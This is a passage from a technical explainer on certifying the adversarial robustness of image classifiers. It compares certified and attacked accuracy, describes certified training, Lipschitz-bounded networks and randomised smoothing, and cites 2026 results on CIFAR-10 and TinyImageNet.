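Rounding can invalidate counterexamples as well as proofs. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that changed the decision on one type of hardware but not on another. In 2026 the organisers therefore checked every counterexample in a fixed software environment and did not penalise those that missed the required output by 10⁻⁴ or less.

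### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves stability within the budget. It cannot exceed accuracy under attack on the same images, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) compared adversarial training with certified training, which includes a verifier's bounds in the loss. An attack underestimates the worst loss in the ball and interval arithmetic overestimates it, so the method trains on a weighted mixture of the two. It also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds, but it works better in training than most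 tighter methods because it produces a smoother loss.

All the networks have the same seven-layer design, and the verifier had up to 600 seconds per image:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
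| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, which is why one of them exceeds the accuracy under AutoAttack. On the full TinyImageNet test set, certified training averaged 27.61%.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of images, but the verifier could prove almost none of them safe. Certified training lowered accuracy under attack by 2.55 percentage points and clean accuracy by 6.68 points, but it allowed the verifier to prove most of the remaining robustness. At 8/255, the drop in clean accuracy was 23 points.

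Time limits still affect these scores. Ladner and colleagues report results for two certifiably trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, with α,β-CROWN given 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided, and the wider one had 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

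### Networks with a bounded slope

A designer can avoid case-splitting by building a network whose slope has a known limit. If no layer can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, the whole network cannot either, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A change of size r then moves the list of logits by at most r, and the difference between any two logits by at most √2 · r. The decision therefore holds out to

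m/√2

A margin of 1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.71. This certificate is deterministic and, as Brau and colleagues point out, takes only one forward pass. It applies the ball bound with a slope limit that holds everywhere by design, so there is no need to estimate the limit from samples.

In an ordinary network, the product of the layer constants usually overestimates how much the output can change, as it did in the two-input network. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every change. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with orthogonal matrices and between 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, and improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a budget of 1. Their networks are far larger than those branch and bound can usually handle, but the method needs a special architecture and cannot certify an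 existing ReLU network.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can use an existing network but changes how it makes decisions. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and predicts the most common class. If p is a lower bound on the probability of that class under the noise, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the prediction holds out to an ℓ2 distance of

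R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. If p is below one half, the classifier abstains.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives typical settings for CIFAR-10: σ = 0.25, 100 noisy copies to choose the class, and another 10,000 to estimate p, with a failure probability of 0.001. A guaranteed radius of 0.25 requires p to be at least 84.1%. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p is only about 99.93%, which limits the radius to 0.80.

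The method does not use gradients, so a flat piece cannot distort its result. In the 100-input network, the class changes when the inputs' sum has risen by 5.05, which is an ℓ2 distance of 0.505. With σ = 0.25, the sum of the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, so about 2.2% of noisy copies cross the boundary. With the exact probability p, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.02 = 0.505, which equals the true distance because the boundary is a flat plane. Estimating p from 10,000 copies reduces the radius to about 0.48.

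The guarantee from smoothing applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Each certificate takes thousands of forward passes and has a small chance of being wrong. De Palma notes that smoothing and Lipschitz bounds both work best for ℓ2 changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 0.25/√3,072, or slightly more than 1/255.
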